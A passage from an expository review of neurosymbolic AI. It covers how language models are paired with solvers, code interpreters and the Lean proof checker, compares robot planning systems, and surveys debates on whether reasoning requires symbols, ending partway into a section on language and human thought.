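All 46 tasks test prediction of the next token, so the reasoning neurons in this study are the ones used for immediate answers. The experiments of Yang and colleagues and of Li and Webb also involve no written steps, while those of Venhoff and colleagues and Yue and colleagues rely mostly on them. If explicit reasoning had separate machinery, removing some components would lower accuracy with written steps but not the accuracy of immediate answers to the same problems. Even that result would be ambiguous, because small errors accumulate over long chains. If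 an ablation made one token in a thousand wrong, it would almost never affect an immediate answer, but a chain of 500 tokens would contain at least one error 39% of the time. Researchers would therefore also need to find components whose removal harms immediate answers but not written reasoning.

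## Joining a language model to a symbolic program

A language model's errors build up over a long chain of steps, whereas an ordinary program can apply the same rule a million times without error. Neurosymbolic systems therefore give part of the work to a program. Which of the model's mistakes this can prevent depends on which part the program does.

### Four ways to divide the work

*Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways of adding symbolic methods to language models. These methods follow four designs. In the first, a program is used only to produce training data. In the second and third, it takes over steps of the reasoning, either as a solver or as an interpreter that runs code. In the fourth, it checks what the model produces.

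| Design | What the program does | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Solves many problems and records the steps for the model to learn from | Slips by the trained model |
| Solver | Derives the answer from the model's translation of the problem | A wrong translation |
| Code | Runs a calculation that the model wrote as a program | A program for the wrong calculation |
| Checker | Accepts or rejects what the model produces | A mistake in the statement it checks against |

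The first design includes Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models, which learned from the traces of a search algorithm, and the robot in *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026). In the latter, a symbolic planner generated random legal moves for the Tower of Hanoi, a robot arm carried them out, and a neural network trained on the recordings. The planner guarantees that the training examples are legal, but not that the network's later behavior will be. The maze and school-mathematics studies found that a model can learn from correct traces and still write invalid ones.

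A model using a solver only has to state the facts and the question, and the solver finds the steps, whereas a model writing code also has to devise the procedure. For example, it might write that Sunday's kiwi count is twice Friday's and leave the multiplication to a Python interpreter.

A model paired with a checker must still find the answer itself, so a checker is most useful when the model can make many attempts. A model that rarely succeeds will often be right at least once in hundreds of attempts, but without a checker nobody would know which attempt to trust.

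Another group of systems trains a network and a logic program together. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them on a task with two handwritten digits, where the training data gives only the sum. Suppose the network gives the first digit a 0.9 probability of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8, and the second a 0.8 probability of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 6. The program then gives a sum of 8 a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If 8 is correct, training makes the network more confident in the 3 and the 5, even without labels for either digit. The network learns to supply the symbols, while the rule for addition stays fixed.

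### A puzzle from English to answer

Here is an invented puzzle: *Ana comes to dinner if Ben comes. Ben or Cleo comes. Cleo does not come. Does Ana come?* The model translates each sentence into a formula, where A means that Ana comes, B that Ben comes, and C that Cleo comes.

| English | Formula | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana comes if Ben comes. | B → A | If B, then A |
| Ben or Cleo comes. | B ∨ C | B or C, or both |
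| Cleo does not come. | ¬C | Not C |

The solver tests whether A follows by assuming the opposite, that Ana stays at home. Then Ben must also stay at home, because Ana would come if Ben came. Cleo is not coming either, so the second sentence would be false. This contradiction proves A. The solver also checks that the three formulas do not contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. The model then reports that Ana comes.

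Adding "only" changes the first sentence to *Ana comes to dinner **only** if Ben comes.* Ana needs Ben to be there, but his coming no longer guarantees hers, so the right formula is A → B. Ben still comes, because Cleo does not, but Ana may or may not come, so the correct answer is that there is not enough information.

If the model misses the word "only" and writes B → A again, the solver will again prove that Ana comes. The proof will be valid, but it will answer the earlier puzzle.

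Suppose a language model translates "Ana comes only if Ben comes" as B → A, where A means that Ana comes and B means that Ben comes. A solver would report a missing bracket, and some systems send such error messages back to the model for correction, but it would not report this mistake because B → A is a well-formed formula. One way to catch the mistake is to have a different model or a person translate the sentence independently. If they write A → B, the solver can search for a situation in which the two formulas disagree, such as one where Ben comes and Ana does not. Someone who knows no logic can tell that the original sentence allows this situation, which shows that B → A is wrong because it rules the situation out.

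Another check is to turn the formula back into English without looking at the original. The formula B → A becomes "If Ben comes, Ana comes", which a reader can compare with the puzzle. Both checks can fail if every translator misreads the sentence in the same way. Sampling several translations from one model and taking the most common answer has the same weakness.

### What solvers and code add to accuracy

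In 2023, language models did much better on logic puzzles when joined to symbolic solvers. Pan and colleagues' *Logic-LM* reported an average improvement of 39.2% over direct answers and 18.4% over chains of thought on five sets of problems. In *LINC*, Olausson and colleagues joined a 15-billion-parameter open model to a theorem prover. The combination outperformed GPT-4's chain-of-thought reasoning by 10 points on ProofWriter, a set of puzzles that a program generated from simple rules.

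GPT-4 gained 26 points on ProofWriter from using the prover. On FOLIO, whose problems people had written in more natural English, it did about equally well with the prover and with a chain of thought. The prover method failed when translating the problem into formulas lost information that the English left implicit, while chains of thought drew conclusions that did not follow or missed ones that needed many steps. These results suggest that a prover's benefit depends on how easily the language can be translated into formulas.

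Reasoning models have since reduced the advantage on problems of moderate size. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* that GPT-5 was competitive with LAMA, a strong conventional planner, on standard planning problems. The language models did worse when meaningful names were replaced with arbitrary ones, a change that would not affect a planner that works only on the form of the symbols. Programs still help a great deal on larger problems, as running code did for GPT-5.6 Sol on Koplow and colleagues' puzzles.

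Two 2026 studies test the solver design on planning from images. In *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, describes a scene in symbols, and a search program finds the plan. This worked far better than having the model plan directly in every domain. The main experiments used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive model, so they are weak evidence of how much the strongest models would gain.

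*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) goes further by preventing illegal steps while the model is writing the plan. The rules are written in PDDL, a language for specifying what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards. A program keeps track of the current state and allows only actions whose conditions hold, so the model doesn't have to work out which actions are possible. With this help, open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters substantially outperformed larger ones that planned directly from images, and used fewer tokens.

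Code can also help a strong model by handling several steps before the model has to run again, a benefit that has little to do with exact calculation. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controls a robot by writing programs. A model that calls one tool at a time usually has to run again after each result, and the results pile up in its input. A program can inspect a result, choose between two actions and retry a failed grasp before it returns control to the model. The paper reports a 14% higher success rate with 65% fewer tokens.

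### A robot that plans with symbols

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a neurosymbolic robot with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Both systems played the Tower of Hanoi in simulation, with blocks in place of disks.

The vision-language-action model was π0, which the company Physical Intelligence had already trained on robot data. Duggan and colleagues trained it further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. One version received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", while another received a correct plan, one instruction at a time.

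The neurosymbolic system learned from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves and no complete games. A program used these demonstrations and labels added by people to infer when each move is possible and what it changes. At test time, a conventional planner worked out the moves, an object detector located the blocks, and small neural networks, each trained for one skill, moved the arm.

| | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan | Neurosymbolic system |
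|---|---|---|---|
| Single moves completed | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Three-block games won | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four-block games won (none in training) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |
| Energy per three-block game (kilojoules) | 7.96 | 6.94 | 0.83 |

Better planning does not explain most of the difference on three blocks. The game takes seven moves, so a robot with a perfect plan and an 87% chance of completing each move would win about 38% of the time, close to π0's 34%. The same calculation for the neurosymbolic system gives 93%, close to its 95%. This calculation treats moves as independent, which is not quite right, since many of π0's games failed early and most of those that got past the beginning succeeded. But Duggan and colleagues attribute most of π0's failures to inaccurate movements, and giving π0 the correct plan did not help, because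 that version was worse at carrying out moves.

With four blocks, both versions of π0 seemed to repeat the movements of the three-block game. The version with a plan put the first block on the right-hand platform, as in the three-block game, although the plan was correct and the instruction was to put the block in the middle.

The researchers also asked three vision-language models for plans. GPT-5 produced an optimal plan in 84% of cases and an invalid one in the rest, while two much smaller models produced no valid plans. Nobody combined GPT-5's plans with the neurosymbolic system's movement networks. If the plans had been equally good for every tower, the combination would have won about 80% of three-block games (0.84 × 0.95). The results therefore support dividing the task into separate skills with precise block positions at least as strongly as they support symbolic planning. The energy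 figures compare training for this one game, which favors a narrow system over a general one.

*NS-VLA* (2026) tested a related idea on a physical robot. The system turns an instruction into a list of simple steps and moves to the next step only when its conditions hold. It succeeded in 60% of 100 trials, compared with 40% of 100 trials for a comparison policy. If the trials are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 6 to 34 points. The researchers also refined the robot's movements with additional training, so the list of steps may not account for the whole gain.

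### How Lean checks a proof

The most demanding checkers are proof assistants, programs in which people or models write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to verify every step. Mathematicians mostly use Lean. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes it in *Lean* (2026) as both a programming language and a proof assistant. A small program called the kernel does the final checking and rejects any step the rules do not allow, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote the proof. Proofs can also build on Mathlib, a large library of verified mathematics. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives this library as the main reason for choosing Lean.

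The first version of the dinner puzzle looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem ana_comes (A B C : Prop)
    (h1 : B → A) (h2 : B ∨ C) (h3 : ¬C) : A :=
  h1 (h2.resolve_right h3)
```

The first two lines are the statement, which names the three assumptions h1, h2 and h3 and ends with the conclusion, A. The last line is the proof, which uses h2 and h3 to conclude that Ben comes, and then h1 to conclude that Ana does. If h1 were A → B, the kernel would reject the proof. But the kernel has no access to the English puzzle, so it cannot detect that someone overlooked the word "only".

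Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a similar example from real mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number of at least 3. A careless Lean version that covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, is false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it, so people would notice the mistake. A version that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If it covered only $n = 4$, a case that Fermat himself proved, Lean would accept a proof that fell far short of the full theorem.

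Reading the statement can take a lot of work. According to Xena, a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The company Axiom's verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of these definitions, and he considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that they are right. This is reasonable because a random mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false, but a proof gives less protection against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

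The kernel can also have bugs. In August 2026, De Moura published an analysis of a bug that affected the kernel's soundness, its guarantee to accept only valid proofs. Lean can export proofs, so a separately written checker can examine them again.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, proves plane geometry theorems by alternating between a language model and a symbolic deduction program. For example, it might have to prove that if sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, the angles at B and C are also equal.

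1. The deduction program derives everything it can from the given facts. If this includes the goal, the proof is finished.
2. If not, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint D of the side BC.
3. The program continues with the new point. AB equals AC, BD equals DC, and AD belongs to both halves, so the two halves are congruent and the angles are equal.
4. If it is still stuck, the model suggests another addition.

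AlphaGeometry's language model learned from 100 million theorems that its symbolic deduction program produced from random diagrams. The deduction program therefore both creates the training data and derives the proofs. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The deduction program solved 14 on its own and 18 with human-written rules for adding points, so the language model's suggestions added at least seven solved problems. A bad suggestion could lead the system into a dead end but could not make it accept a false step.

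AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, works in Lean and covers other areas of mathematics.

1. A language model translates about a million problems from English into tens of millions of Lean statements.
2. A second network tries to prove or disprove each one by suggesting one step at a time. Lean carries out the step and reports what remains to be proved.
3. When Lean accepts a complete proof, the network learns from it by reinforcement learning and moves on to harder statements.
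4. For a very hard problem, the system creates many variations of it and practises on those, sometimes for days.

A wrong translation does little harm in training, because the result is still a well-defined problem to practise on. In the contest, it would have meant solving the wrong problem, so people translated the 2024 olympiad problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, and an improved AlphaGeometry solved one. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. A year later, models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard while working entirely in natural language.

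### Finding a proof and checking one

In AlphaProof, Lean guides the search for a proof. Models can now find difficult proofs first and translate them into Lean afterwards. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results from August 2026 that an early version of Astra produced for about $2,000 worth of tokens. The model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into papers, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs.

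On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an internal model solved or made progress on 372 open problems. By OpenAI's count, it fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

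About 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released came with Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three that had no Lean code. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would not have accepted a proof containing that error.

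A paper can come with Lean code even though Lean has not checked its main result. Of 290 theorems with code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and notes that OpenAI never said it did. One of those papers offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A few days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Buzzard said that many of these checks had still not happened, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

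The distinction also matters for OpenAI's six papers of 4 December, which present a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is the same as that sphere for the purposes of calculus. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and Lean accepted the proof of one, according to a public build report. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers also contain broader results, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples. The Lean proof does not cover those results.

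Models can also check proofs they did not find. Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes how an internal Anthropic model translated a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, following a 1995 account by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling the 13 million lines of code, so he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The mathematical ideas were already known, so the model's achievement was to supply every missing detail.

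A checked proof establishes its theorem however the model found it. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about how the model reasons.

### When a solver is worth using

A solver that never makes a mistake is as accurate as the translation it receives. Suppose a model translates a problem correctly with probability $t$, and when it works alone gets each of $n$ steps right with probability $q$. If any error spoils the answer, the solver is the better choice when

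$$t > q^n$$

With $t$ = 90% and $q$ = 99%, the solver becomes worthwhile from 11 steps onwards. If the model improves to 99.9% per step, that threshold rises to 106 steps. As models get more accurate per step, a solver is therefore useful only for longer problems, unless the models also get better at translating.

Translation gets harder as the description of a problem gets longer. If a model translates each sentence correctly 99% of the time, it gets all of a 20-sentence problem right only 82% of the time. Solvers are therefore best suited to problems with a short description and a long solution, such as the Tower of Hanoi, whose rules fit in a few lines however many disks there are. The model may do better alone when the description is long and the solution is short, as with a question about a long contract that takes two steps to answer.

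Some problems start out in a formal language, such as a database query or a precise software specification, so they need no translation. The case for using a solver or checker is clearest for these problems when a mistake would be serious. Even when a model has to translate, a solver can be worth using if a person can review the result. People can read ten formulas more reliably than 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and a disagreement between the solver and the unaided model is a good reason to check.

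A solver helps least when the difficulty lies in what the question leaves out. For the earlier question about catching river water in an upright cup, the formula would have to include the fact that water falls from above at a waterfall, and a model that can supply that fact has already answered the question.

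## What the evidence implies for neurosymbolic AI

A solver can be worth using on long problems even if reasoning does not require one. Advocates of neurosymbolic AI often make a stronger claim, that a system cannot reason reliably without a symbolic component. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reliable reasoning requires exact operations on discrete symbols.
2. Neural networks do not perform such operations reliably.
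3. A system that reasons reliably therefore needs a symbolic component as well as a network.

### The case for hybrids

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that logical reasoning must still work when the symbols change, and must support inferences such as "A is greater than B and B is greater than C, so A is greater than C". They think language models may do well on tasks that appeared in their training but struggle with slight variations, and conclude that a solver "distinct from the LLM machinery is unavoidable". They also expect symbolic components to make systems easier to explain and to stop them from producing forbidden outputs. But they describe the hybrid approach as likely necessary for progress, not sufficient.

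The evidence that networks are unreliable includes *The Illusion of Thinking* and a 2022 study of planning, which both tested models that are now old. Newer results, such as those of Koplow and colleagues, support the narrower claim that networks make few mistakes on short problems and many on long ones. The length at which models start to fail also changes from one generation to the next.

Even if both premises are true, a network might be able to correct its own mistakes without a solver. A bookkeeper who gets one sum in a hundred wrong can add every column twice. If the second pass catches 99% of the mistakes, only one sum in 10,000 stays wrong. A model can also recheck its written steps, but whatever caused a mistake the first time may cause it to miss the mistake the second time. The better argument for a solver is that it doesn't share the network's weaknesses.

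*Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) treats adding a solver as only one option and mainly proposes a repeating cycle. Researchers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason formally about them, and train a smaller network on the results before it learns from more data. Suppose a network learns from pictures which of two block towers is taller. If researchers can extract the rule that X > Y and Y > Z imply X > Z, a program can apply it to towers of any height. The same rule works for handwritten digits, although a picture of a 7 doesn't show that 7 is greater than 4.

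In this view, discrete rules also stop errors from building up. A network that repeatedly feeds approximate results back into itself becomes less accurate, while a program can follow A → B, B → C and C → D through any number of steps without error.

The rules can still be wrong. One example is Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write common sense as logical rules and described in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). Given the rules that people love their children and that seeing someone you love makes you smile, Cyc can conclude that seeing your child would make you smile, but both rules have exceptions. If each rule in a 50-step chain held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 50 would hold only about 61% of the time, even if a program applied them perfectly. Rules extracted from a network can also be wrong even with perfect fidelity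 (a measure of how closely they match the network), because they reproduce the network's mistakes. d'Avila Garcez also concedes that extracting knowledge from large language models may be impossible because of their size, so no one has yet shown that the cycle works on the systems it is meant to improve.

The same article dismisses chain of thought as trial and error, and cites *GSM-Symbolic* for the claim that merely changing names can dramatically affect performance, but GPT-4o's score in that study hardly changed. The objection that errors accumulate applies better to continuous thoughts than to written steps, which round off small errors.

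### Whether a model that writes is already a hybrid

A language model that writes out its steps might already combine neural and symbolic approaches, with the network doing the computing and the text holding the symbols. *Learning and Reasoning with Model-Grounded Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) similarly treats models trained to follow instructions as symbolic systems, in which the instructions are the symbols and the model's internal representations give them meaning. By contrast, d'Avila Garcez argues that taking in and producing symbols does not make a language model neurosymbolic.

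A written chain of reasoning gives a model the exact memory of a symbolic system, but not its exact rules. When a model tracks the five cups in writing, a line such as C E D A B stays as written, so the text is a symbolic memory. But the network generates the next line, and nothing forces it to swap the right letters. Writing out the steps may be enough to solve a problem, but it does not guarantee a correct answer.

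### Reasoning by imitation

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) questions whether reasoning requires understanding symbols. It defines reasoning as solving problems or producing new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and argues that imitating a person who thinks aloud can be enough. A reasoning model can read what it has written, find a mistake and try something else, so the old comparison with a parrot is misleading. People also learn many methods by imitation and use them without knowing why they work.

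Kempt and Lavie consider whether a model's written chain of thought expresses a symbolic process inside the network. They call this "hidden neurosymbolism" and see little reason to believe in it so far, though they don't rule it out.

Their argument does not refute the case for hybrids, because that case concerns reliable reasoning, and they accept that simulated reasoning is brittle and that one wrong step can spoil the rest. They also define reasoning in a way that leaves largely open what the written steps contribute. Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models on traces from the wrong mazes, and the models imitated the form of a search and usually found a correct path through familiar mazes. By a purely behavioural standard these models reasoned, even though the search they wrote down was not the one that solved the maze.

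### Symbols as tools

Andrew Lampinen (2026) argues in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* that neural networks reason formally in much the same way as people use pen and paper for calculations they cannot do in their heads. The idea goes back to a 1986 chapter from David Rumelhart and James McClelland's research group, which modelled thinking with neural networks. The group held that people are better at recognising patterns than at logic. Writing a problem down breaks it into steps simple enough to recognise, as when 12 × 34 becomes 12 × 4 and 12 × 30. With practice, people can do some of this in their heads, though only approximately.

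Bai and colleagues' multiplication model fits this account, because it was trained with written steps before it learned to multiply without them. Like most schoolchildren, it was taught the method rather than inventing it.

Lampinen's main example from AI is the International Mathematical Olympiad, where a 2025 system that worked in natural language outperformed Google DeepMind's 2024 formal systems. Lampinen concludes that performance improved when designers no longer required each step to be formally verifiable. The comparison can't establish this, because language models also improved during that year. It does show that a formal language was not necessary for finding those proofs.

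Lampinen accepts that a model may use a solver to check its work, as a mathematician might, but denies that this makes the solver the source of the intelligence. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (2023) similarly describes symbols as tools for communicating, including with oneself, while the thinking happens in patterns of neural activity. Someone who holds this view can agree with Belle and Marcus that a system should include a solver, but disagree with them about what kind of process finds the ideas.

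### General methods against built-in structure

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The bitter lesson" that methods which use more computing power for search and learning have repeatedly overtaken systems built on human knowledge, for example in chess. In 2025, he told *Nature* that the lesson still applies and that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

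This is a serious objection to Cyc, which holds more than 25 million hand-made rules and facts. It is a weaker objection to a Python interpreter, which contains no knowledge of chess or families, so the model still has to learn what to compute. Sutton's lesson also supports using search, and a program needs exact rules to search through legal moves. According to Scientific American, the best chess program, Stockfish, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of moves.

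Built-in structure can also reduce the amount of data a system needs. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao built a system in which a neural network recognises objects and a symbolic program answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. By Mao's estimate, a purely neural system needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, the hybrid still reaches 92%. Even if Sutton is right about which methods work best when data and computing power are plentiful, a designer with 7,000 examples would do better to build the structure in.

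### Whether running code vindicates the hybrid view

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus argues that the two models proved him right. OpenAI's o3 could call a Python interpreter, and xAI's Grok 4 scored much higher on a difficult exam with tools than without them. Marcus calls such systems neurosymbolic "by definition" and quotes François Chollet's view that the definition is universally accepted.

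*The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026) broadens the claim in discussing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code's leaked source code included a component of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, which Marcus describes as largely one big set of if-then rules. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

Marcus has a good case against the view that symbolic components are useless. In 2018, Geoffrey Hinton said that all recent progress had come from data and none from "people putting programs inside". Running programs has since helped language models a great deal with long, exact work.

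The argument about Claude Code is weaker. Marcus doesn't compare the same model with and without the if-then rules, so he hasn't shown that the rules made Claude Code better. Almost all software contains if-then rules, including the software that picks a language model's next token. If such rules are enough to make a system neurosymbolic, then every working language model is neurosymbolic, and no result could count against the approach.

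Researchers do not agree on a definition of neurosymbolic AI. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, propose a formal definition that combines logic with "beliefs", which are weights such as the probability that a picture shows a 3. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) requires predefined symbols and rules, together with learning and logical reasoning. By contrast, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, allow the symbolic part to be any computer program. They extend their analysis to networks trained to respect the equations of physics and to industrial products in which ordinary code connects several networks.

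The choice of definition decides which systems count:

| System | Logic combined with beliefs | Any program the model uses as a tool | Any if-then code around the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recogniser trained together with a logic program | Yes | Not as a tool | Yes |
| Language model that runs Python | Not usually | Yes | Yes |
| Language model that only writes out its steps | No | No | Yes |

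Belle and Marcus leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that checks whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. A SAT solver's answer follows from the formula, whoever wrote it, but an interpreter only guarantees that a program runs as written, and a model could write a program that guesses.

A testable claim would name the component and the task. For example, someone could predict that a language model with a SAT solver will produce more correct timetables than the same model with the same computing budget and no solver, and that the gap will widen as the number of constraints grows. Such predictions can fail, as GPT-5 was already competitive with a conventional planner on standard planning problems.

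### Three roles for symbols

People who agree that AI "needs symbols" may have different claims in mind:

- The network must represent discrete symbols in its hidden states and apply rules to them.
- The system must write symbols down outside the network and work from them, whether the network or a program reads them.
- The network may work in any way it likes, but a program with explicit rules must verify the results.

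An old argument for needing symbols inside the network begins with the observation that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn took this as evidence that the mind builds thoughts out of symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) replies that modern networks recombine ideas in comparable ways, so the behaviour no longer shows what kind of mechanism produced it. Even with GPT-2, about 67% of the generated sentences had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. The paper suggests that a symbolic system may correctly describe the problem that a mind or network has to solve, while the mechanism only approximates that system.

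Networks develop something like symbols. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) found representations in many models that combine a code for each item with a code for its role, much as a sentence distinguishes who chases from who is chased. But these networks implement symbol systems only approximately, and they don't always need even approximate symbols to get the right answer. Some of Li and Webb's networks solved new problems while hardly relying on roles. Designers therefore have little reason to build exact symbols into a network just to make it reason, though a network without them may fail on less familiar problems.

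Whether a system needs symbols outside the network depends on its architecture. If the usual conjectures hold, a transformer with a fixed number of layers needs written steps for some long problems, but looped layers could in theory replace those steps when the problem is deterministic. In practice, trained models still rely on written steps for hard problems. Griffiths and colleagues add that today's networks learned from language, mathematics and code, and some were also trained with symbolic checkers. The abilities of a network that never wrote anything down might therefore still come from symbols that people and programs had written.

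The need for verification has the strongest support, and it implies the least about how a network reasons. Chiatti and colleagues allow for this need by separating a system's reasoning from the assurances it can give. AlphaProof's network cannot explain the steps it suggests, but Lean guarantees that the finished proof is correct. Such a guarantee requires a formal definition of correctness, which exists for a theorem but not for most advice, essays or medical decisions.

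### What each finding would mean for design

If written steps are essential because of their content, designers should keep them and make them easy for a program to use. A model that already writes 48 and 360 can pass them to a calculator with almost no extra work. If arbitrary symbols work as well as English, designers could also train models to write in a formal notation, which would leave less to translate. But a solver might still be unnecessary, because the network might carry out the steps well enough by itself.

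If models can reason just as accurately in hidden states, they would not need written steps, and a program would have no intermediate results to work on. A designer who wanted guarantees would have to check the final answer or action, or extract rules from the network as d'Avila Garcez proposes. Continuous thoughts have come closest to replacing written steps on problems that need few real steps. For those problems, adding a solver would probably help more with guarantees than with accuracy.

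If models follow rules reliably only when a program checks them, the important choice is where to put the checker. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and it can retry whatever the checker rejects. The table shows the average number of steps it would have to write.

| Length of solution | Checker sees only the finished solution | Checker sees every step |
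|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | About 270 | About 101 |
| 1,000 steps | About 23 million | About 1,010 |

If a solution takes $n$ steps and each step succeeds with probability $q$, a network that retries after each failed check generates an average of $n/q^n$ steps when only the final result is checked, and $n/q$ when every step is checked. Checking every step prevents the build-up of errors that worries d'Avila Garcez without requiring the network to be more accurate.

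The calculation assumes that the checker can recognise a bad step. Lean can reject an invalid step in a proof, but it doesn't check whether a valid step brings the proof closer to the theorem, so a model could write thousands of valid steps without reaching it. Retrying also helps only if the model sometimes gets the step right. If it makes the same mistake every time, the designer will need a better model or a program that carries out the step instead.

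Those remedies apply to different failures. On Koplow and colleagues' larger puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol mainly had trouble carrying out a known procedure, so it needed a program to execute the steps. A model that cannot find the idea for a proof needs better suggestions, and a checker can only rule out bad ones. Adding tools also creates a new source of error, because the network has to choose among them and interpret their output. Chiatti and colleagues warn that a wrong choice early in a long task can spoil the later steps, and that the risk grows with the number and variety of tools.

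## Whether human reasoning depends on language

Working through a hard problem can feel like talking to oneself, and a model's chain of thought reads like a transcript of that talk. If people reasoned in words, we would have some reason to expect language and reasoning to be linked in machines too. Neuroscientists have tested whether people do by measuring activity in the brain's language areas during reasoning, and by giving reasoning problems to people who have lost the ability to use language.

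### Three views of language and thought

Many philosophers and linguists have held that people do their complex thinking in a natural language, such as English. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, cite Ludwig Wittgenstein, Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett, Noam Chomsky and Peter Carruthers as examples. They also cite researchers such as Dedre Gentner and Gary Lupyan, who make the weaker claim that language is a tool that supports thinking.

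A rival view is that people form their thoughts without language and use language to communicate them. Aristotle wrote that speech and writing differ between peoples, but the mental acts behind them are the same for everyone. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) defends this view with evidence from neuroscience.

In 1975, Jerry Fodor proposed that people think in a language of thought, a mental code built from parts, as a sentence is. The code is not English or any other language people speak, so his proposal is compatible with the view that English is only a tool for communication. A more recent version treats thoughts as small programs that can also handle uncertain knowledge. Kean and colleagues find this version promising, but they also mention accounts in which people reason with mental models of a situation or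 with templates drawn from experience.

Kean and colleagues argue that the similar structure of thoughts and sentences is weak evidence that people think in sentences. Both seem to consist of parts arranged in a hierarchy, but computer programs and melodies have this structure too.

Claims about language and thought also differ in strength. Fedorenko and colleagues sort them by how much of thought they cover, whether language is necessary or merely helpful, whether they concern language in general or features of particular languages, and whether language matters throughout life or only while a child is learning. Tests on adults can refute the claim that nobody can reason logically without grammar, but they provide much less evidence about whether learning the word "same" helps a child grasp the idea of sameness.

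### Three reasoning tasks in a scanner

If people reason in language, the brain's language areas should become more active as reasoning gets harder, and people who lose language should reason badly. Kean and colleagues tested both predictions.

For the first, the researchers scanned 29 healthy adults with fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Each person read sentences and lists of made-up words. The areas that responded more strongly to the sentences make up the language network, which responds selectively when people understand or produce language. The researchers located this network separately in each person because areas that handle other demanding tasks lie close by, and averaging over many brains can make them hard to tell apart.

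Subsets of the 29 then did three reasoning tasks, each with an easier condition for comparison.

| Task | People | Harder condition | Easier condition |
|---|---|---|---|
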